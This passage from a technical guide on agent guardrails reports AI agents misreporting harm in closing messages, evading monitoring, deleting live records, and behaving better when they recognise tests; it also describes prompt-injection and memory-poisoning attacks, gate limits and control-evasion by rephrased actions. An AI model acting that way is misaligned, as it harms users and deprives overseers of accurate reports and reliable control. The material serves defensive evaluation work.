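Suppose a defence faces two harmless reads and one money transfer, none of them needed. If it allows the reads and blocks the transfer, its leakage is 2 ÷ 29 = 0.07. If it blocks the reads and allows the transfer, its leakage is 27 ÷ 29 = 0.93.

The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policy. The last two rows are reference points that Sharma and colleagues built from the benchmark's own solutions.

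| Defence | Leakage | Attacks it would have allowed | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, a model that predicts the user's decision | 0.081 | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent, a list of permitted calls updated during the task | 0.103 | 34 of 609 | 0 |
| AC4A, a policy written once per task | 0.111 | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
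| Claude Code auto mode | 0.301 | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| List of permitted tool names | 0.355 | 99 of 609 | – |
| List of permitted tools and exact inputs | 0.002 | 1 of 609 | – |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 88% of tasks with Progent and 51% with AC4A. A defence can therefore limit leakage and still let agents complete most of their tasks. The differences in leakage among the first four defences are too small to rank them reliably.

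Auto mode left much more open, partly because it has a different aim. It tries to block dangerous actions, whereas Ajar also counts harmless calls that the task does not need, though leakage gives these little weight. Auto mode refused only 1% to 3% of the calls a task was entitled to make, compared with 32% for CaMeL on the same calls. But it would have allowed 74 attacks, so an operator who uses it should put narrower access limits in front of it.

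The two reference rows show how much the precision of those limits matters. Permission to "issue refunds" is like the list of tool names, while permission to "refund order 5512, up to $180, to the original card" is close to the list of exact inputs. Nobody has a perfect list before a real task starts, but a system can narrow its permissions as it learns more. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its list during a task, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161.

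The benchmark's own success conditions confirmed only 27% of the labels, and Ajar's rules supplied the rest. The study also tested each defence separately, so it doesn't show what gaps would remain if they were combined.

### What a gate can enforce

Some rules are impossible to enforce by approving or blocking one action at a time. Ray analyses a gate, a program that decides whether to allow each action before it runs and can't reverse the action afterwards.

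If the gate always knows the relevant facts, it can block every violation of a rule without blocking any permitted behaviour, provided that each violation is recognisable as soon as the offending action is proposed. For example, the gate can enforce "Never refund more than $500 to one customer in a day" by keeping a running total. It can also enforce "Send nothing after the user withdraws access."

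A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because when the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't know whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has already been sent. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm.

An operator can work around this in two ways. Staging can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, so the irreversible step comes last. Or the operator can change the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which a gate can enforce.

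Complicated rules can also be hard to check before anyone uses them. Ray proves that if a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can determine this for any set of rules in a simpler language of caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

Many rules also depend on a judgement that may be wrong, such as whether an email contains private data. The information available to the checkers then sets a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate, and no combination of checkers using only that information can do better. A second checker can still help if the first uses the information poorly. Better information can lower both rates, as it did when Yang and colleagues stated the authorization scope.

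Small miss rates also build up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 harmful proposals and a checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically until a gate first blocks them, after which one stops and the other tries a different harmful action. Recordings made without a gate can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked, so Ray reran a small agent with gates in place.

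| | Attacks that succeeded in 949 runs | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | – | 25% |
| Lenient gate | 30 | 12% | 24% |
| Strict gate | 4 | 78% | 18% |

The strict gate made the agent safer by blocking most of its work, and the lenient gate's improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray attributes the new attacks to the agent's response to being blocked, though variation in the agent's behavior from run to run would also cause some.

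### Keeping controls out of the agent's reach

The $500 limit is unreliable if the refund agent can edit the file that contains it. A spending counter in the agent's notes or a log in its project folder is unreliable for the same reason. An agent might change any of these just to finish its job.

Rules, budgets and logs should therefore belong to a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot change. The harness should write the log itself, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. NVIDIA says its OpenShell logs each refused request with the destination, the program that made the request and the reason for the refusal. OpenShell also keeps a history of policy changes, so an investigator can see which rules applied at the time.

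### The OWASP list and NVIDIA's platform

Operators can use OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025), a list of risks, to look for any that no layer covers. The first entry, agent goal hijack, includes the hidden sentence in the refund request. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The second is tool misuse, with an incident involving Amazon's assistant Q as the example, and the third includes leaked credentials.

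FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The security company Aikido summarizes the list's guiding principle, least agency, as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege because it also limits how much an agent decides alone. The list covers security, so an operator who relied on it alone would have no reason to add decision totals.

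NVIDIA arranges its controls in layers. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), has two main parts. The first, OpenShell, runs on the computer's main processor and puts each agent in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell denies access by default, grants permissions for the declared task and enforces them outside the agent's own process. The second part, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor that handles network traffic. In NVIDIA's largest systems, this processor sits on the only path between the agent and the model.

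An agent that broke out of its sandbox and took over the main processor would still have to get its model calls past Sentry. This makes the two layers more independent than two programs on one machine could be. But a network processor presumably can't detect a background script deleting a local file, so preventing that still depends on the sandbox. The design also requires NVIDIA hardware.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes an order in which companies can add controls. The first phase moves agents from employees' computers to separate virtual machines, blocks network connections by default, requires human approval for every action that changes something, and collects logs in one place. The second phase adds OpenShell's sandbox, signed policies, and a proxy that uses passwords on the agent's behalf without revealing them.

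Starting with limits on the machines and the network makes sense because they work whatever the agent does. Requiring approval for every change is harder to justify because it is likely to cause approval fatigue. A company that adopts this design would do better to introduce the sandbox earlier and require approval only for changes it cannot undo.

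## Testing guardrails before and after deployment

Even sensibly layered guardrails may not work as the operator expects. A sandbox may have failed to start, or a backup may not restore. Tests reveal such faults early by giving the agent tasks where it can make mistakes without causing damage.

### What a test contains

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported agent failures as tests. Their version of the Replit database deletion has the four parts that a useful test needs:

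1. **A realistic environment with expendable data.** The agent works offline on a software project during a code freeze. The project's automated tests share a database with the live site, which holds 1,206 invented records.
2. **A task.** A user reports that a search feature in a demo application is broken.
3. **A record of permitted effects.** The agent may repair the demo application, but every record in the live database must survive.
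4. **A check of the final state.** After the run, an ordinary program looks in the database to see whether the records are still there.

Running the project's tests is a routine way to confirm a repair, but if the agent runs them here, they rebuild a table in the shared database and erase the live records.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the fourth part. In this study, closing messages omitted or denied the harm in 18 of 49 harmful runs with GPT-5.6-luna and in 77 of 136 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The check also has to cover more than files and databases, because leaking a password changes neither. The program therefore also reads the sent mail and the network log.

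Tests can also be faulty, so before testing any model, Wang and colleagues run a reckless script, which must trigger the check, and a careful one, which must not. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found a faulty check in an existing benchmark. It looked for a tool in a folder that their security policy had made read-only. All 36 attempts failed, but 29 passed once the check also accepted the tool in the agent's own workspace.

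Two earlier projects established this kind of testing. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, which made it easier to try many risky situations. AgentDojo (2024) tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions planted in the data their tools returned. Imitated tools can get details wrong, such as which files a deletion command will match, so newer suites often run real programs in disposable containers.

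### Testing resistance to attack

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,254 test conversations, of which 742 are harmless and 1,512 contain an attempt to make the agent do damage. The paper tests them on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on the user's own computer, with eleven models. Each conversation started in a fresh container.

Of the attacks, 786 use techniques known from chatbots. The other 726 exploit features chatbots lack, for example by spreading a harmful request over several turns or hiding it in a file the agent will later trust. Ma and colleagues ran every attack three times.

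| Share of attacks that succeeded | Known techniques | Techniques designed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| In at least two | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| In all three | 8.9% | 21.8% |

The first row is the headline result, but it overstates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance is the average of the three rows, about 15% for known techniques and 34% for the new ones. The two groups contain different test cases, so the gap only roughly measures how much stronger the new techniques are. The gap did appear with all eleven models, though.

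Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, which could be a problem. A human who labelled 200 runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 193.

One case shows why a test should continue after the attack. A file of team "conventions" contained an instruction to include full login details in documents. All eleven agents saved the instruction to memory, but nothing leaked in the next task. When a user later asked for a guide for a new colleague, every agent put the login details in it.

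Ma and colleagues also tested two models built to flag unsafe conversations, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard. Both missed most of the harmful runs, flagging between 2.7% and 17.8% of them.

### Measuring the cost of restrictions

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restricting an agent's access interferes with its work. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy limited connections to an approved list of about 200 sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Before each run, a program attempted forbidden operations to confirm that every restriction was active.

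All 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more under the policy, but the size of each change varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, while its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by only 21%. Part of each drop in success was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

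Agents seldom gave up early and more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. An operator should therefore measure costs with the restrictions on before choosing a spending limit. The study did not test whether the restrictions would have prevented any harm.

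### Measuring needless caution

An agent can also take precautions that the facts already make unnecessary. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 200 pairs of coding tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ in a single fact. For example, a project might have a service that automatically tests every change. An agent that runs the whole test suite there duplicates work, but the same step could be sensible in a project without the service.

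Luo and colleagues ran eight models 9,600 times in total. When the deciding fact was present, the models still took needless precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Of the runs with needless precautions, 92.7% passed the task check, so the problem would not show up in a benchmark that scores only finished work.

Twenty developers rated completed runs without knowing which model had produced them or how the study had classified them. On average, they gave runs with needless precautions 2.58 out of 5 and the other runs 3.85.

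Operators may want some of the behavior that counts as a fault here. For example, Luo and colleagues treat a backup as unnecessary if the user has said that a deletion is final. But a backup is often easy to make, and it protects a user who was mistaken.

### Why safety and task completion belong together

A safety score means little without a completion score, because an agent that does nothing causes no harm. In Ma and colleagues' tests, agent-specific attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.4, at 15.2%, and the model completed 85.0% of the harmless tasks. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 16.7% of the time, and it completed 94.6% of the tasks. An operator who compared only the attack success rates would choose GPT-5.4 and lose almost ten percentage points of task completion for a 1.5-point reduction in successful attacks.

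Wang and colleagues tested a guardrail in which a simulated user approved only the actions that a task required. None of the five models they tested caused harm with this control, but GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. A real user would also make mistakes that the simulated one did not.

The most useful single figure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and had only permitted effects. Separate completion and harm rates aren't enough to calculate it. If an agent finishes 90 of 100 tasks and causes harm in 10 runs, it could have finished anywhere from 80 to 90 tasks without harm.

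### Turning incidents into tests

Test suites often concentrate on attacks, but many real accidents have no attacker. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system that takes its tests from public reports. Their catalogue lists 199 verified incidents in which an agent's own choice caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

| First reported | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
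| 2025 | 50 | 13 |
| January to October 2026 | 59 | 77 |

The rise from 13 to 77 does not show that agents became more dangerous, because people also used them more and reported more. Of the 199 incidents, 28 come from AI developers' own evaluations, which developers may have become more willing to disclose.

ROGUE-AI turns a report into a test in five steps:

1. A model compares the report with the most detailed source it can find. Of the 253 reports collected, 76 needed corrections and 2 conflicted with their sources, including the story about the Swedish television series.
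2. A second model restates the report as a claim about cause. For Replit, the claim is that a database shared with the live site led an agent to erase live records while it was fixing something else.
3. A third model builds two copies of the environment that differ only in the suspected cause. In the second copy, the project's tests use a temporary database.
4. A model from another company reviews both copies, and the reckless and careful scripts try them out.
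5. The agents work in each copy several times, and an ordinary program decides whether harm occurred.

Agents erased the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one, so the shared database caused the deletions, not the task or the code freeze.

Wang and colleagues built 108 tests from 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the suspected cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

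ROGUE-AI reportedly reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 tests, but that figure overstates how often current models did so. The five current models reproduced it in 57 tests, which is the relevant number for an operator who uses such models. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more did so only after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns.

Agents caused harm more often without an attacker than when they were given planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with planted instructions but caused harm in 26% of runs without an attacker. The other four models showed a similar pattern. Among the 72 incidents that did real harm outside tests, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection. An operator who tests only for prompt injection would miss most of these failures.

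The rebuilt incidents can also be used to test guardrails. With controls such as allowlists and spending caps, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of some actions so that they no longer matched the controls' rules, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs. The two figures are not directly comparable because only some of the tests had such variants. Still, an operator should include rephrased actions in any test of a fixed rule.

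### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a guardrail has a probability *p* of failing in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 720 independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.4%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, they count as only 72 independent trials, and the limit is nearer 4%.

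Most cases fall between these extremes. The effective number of independent runs is roughly the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
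| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

ROGUE-AI found that differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. An operator who can do 720 runs will therefore usually learn more from 720 different scenarios than from 72 scenarios run ten times each. Some repetition is still useful for finding out how consistently an agent behaves.

Small samples are weak evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues ran the Replit test in the actual Codex CLI and Claude Code products, and neither deleted the records in three attempts. At 95% confidence, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. To show at the same confidence level that a guardrail fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an operator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

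### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

Even a precise result applies only to the mix of cases in the suite. Suppose a permission checker fails on 40% of ambiguous requests and 0.1% of clear ones. In a suite where half the requests are ambiguous, it fails about 20% of the time. At a company where only 1% of requests are ambiguous, it fails about 0.5% of the time. Test designers deliberately choose difficult cases, as in AmPermBench, because easy ones reveal little.

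A test suite can also underestimate how often attacks will succeed. An attacker who discovers a weakness will use it repeatedly, so a case that makes up 1% of the suite could make up most of the attacks on a particular company.

Logs of ordinary work give a more direct estimate of how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from the research lab Transluce and a public dataset. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. These rates describe those users and their agents, so another company would have to measure its own rates.

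### From recorded work to wider release

An operator can get from test results to real use in stages, each of which gives the agent slightly more power. The shop with the refund agent might do it like this:

1. **Replay of recorded work.** The agent handles last month's requests in a copy of the shop's systems, with an imitation payment service. Staff compare its refunds with the ones they actually made. They should examine each disagreement, since the original decision may have been the wrong one.
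2. **Observation without authority.** The agent reads new requests as they arrive and proposes refunds, but staff handle the requests as usual and its proposals have no effect. The shop now sees messages that nobody selected. It still doesn't see how customers respond to the agent.
3. **Limited release.** The agent handles 5% of requests and can pay refunds of up to $50, each after an hour's delay.
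4. **Wider release.** The shop raises one limit at a time. If errors increase, it knows which change to reverse.

Before each stage, the shop should decide what would make it stop or go back. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 observed requests, its true error rate could still be 1%, by the formula above. If the agent then handles all 5,000 refund requests the shop receives in a month, a 1% error rate would mean 50 wrong refunds. These would cost at most $2,500 with a $50 cap on each refund, which the shop might accept, but could cost $25,000 with a $500 cap.

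Observation gives a good estimate of how often guardrails block legitimate actions but a poor estimate of how often they miss harmful ones, because harmful proposals are rare. If 20 in every 10,000 proposals are harmful, the shop can expect about two in its first 1,000. It can learn faster by adding known bad proposals, such as a second refund for the same order, and counting how many the guardrails stop.

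### Drills and retesting

Some controls operate so rarely that a fault could go unnoticed for months. The operator can test these controls by triggering them in a copy of the system.

| Drill | What the operator does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | Deletes the data with the agent's own credentials, tries to delete the backup with them too, then restores | The backup survives, and the restored data is complete and usable within an acceptable time |
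| Budget exhaustion | Sets a budget that runs out halfway through a task | Subagents and background processes stop, the harness saves the work, and a resumed run repeats no payment |
| Bias | Sends new paired applications through the complete agent | Results differ between groups by no more than chance would explain |
| Forbidden action | Attempts one banned action by every route the agent could use | The control refuses each attempt and logs it |

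Running these drills on a schedule is useful because backups and credentials can change even when nobody changes the agent. The bias test should use new applications each time. If the operator keeps adjusting the agent until it passes on the same set, a pass is no longer evidence of how it treats other applicants.

The operator should also retest after any change to the model, the harness, the standing instructions or a tool. A tool can change without the operator's knowledge. In one of ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the harness identified the approved tool by name, and in none of 16 runs when it checked a digital fingerprint of the description before each call. An operator could use the same fingerprint to decide when to retest.

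Retesting can be cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running their tests on one more model at $0.54 to $47. When they added Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63 tests. Another 30 tests produced no usable result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Operators should list such tests separately instead of counting them as passes, because the agent never received the task.

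### Agents that recognize tests

Test results are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does after deployment. Current models often recognize tests but seldom say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching an agent's output for remarks about being in a test would miss most cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to near the level of American models within a few months.

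An agent that can recognize tests may look safer than it is. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut 30% of the time in real work and in tests it doesn't recognize, but only 5% of the time in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the operator will measure a rate of 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%), a third of the rate in real work.

Some agents may already behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a test, telling the agent that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers one test environment.

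A model that recognizes a test can also look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Agents can also look less safe in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test measured made a large difference. Performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was told the correct purpose or an incorrect one. For example, an agent might bypass a restriction because it thinks the test measures persistence.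 OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests. The comparison also depends on how closely the real decisions match those in the tests.

Knowing how often a model recognizes a test is therefore not enough to correct the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, which an operator would need to know.

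An operator can estimate how knowing about a test changes an agent's behavior by running each scenario with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test. Removing obvious clues also helps. Wang and colleagues never name a tool after the failure they are looking for, since an agent that sees a tool called "delete production database" could guess the purpose. Operators can also compare test results with logs of real work, though this check may become less reliable. The AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

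Guardrails that don't rely on a model are easier to test because they work the same way whatever the agent believes. A spending cap blocks the same payments in a test as in real use, so an operator can test it by sending forbidden requests directly, without an agent. A permission checker is a model, like the agent, so it too might detect a test and behave differently.

More realistic tests are harder for agents to recognize, but they can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had internet access, as real attackers would, and in a few runs used it against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and resumed most of the work after tightening its controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing its test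 design.
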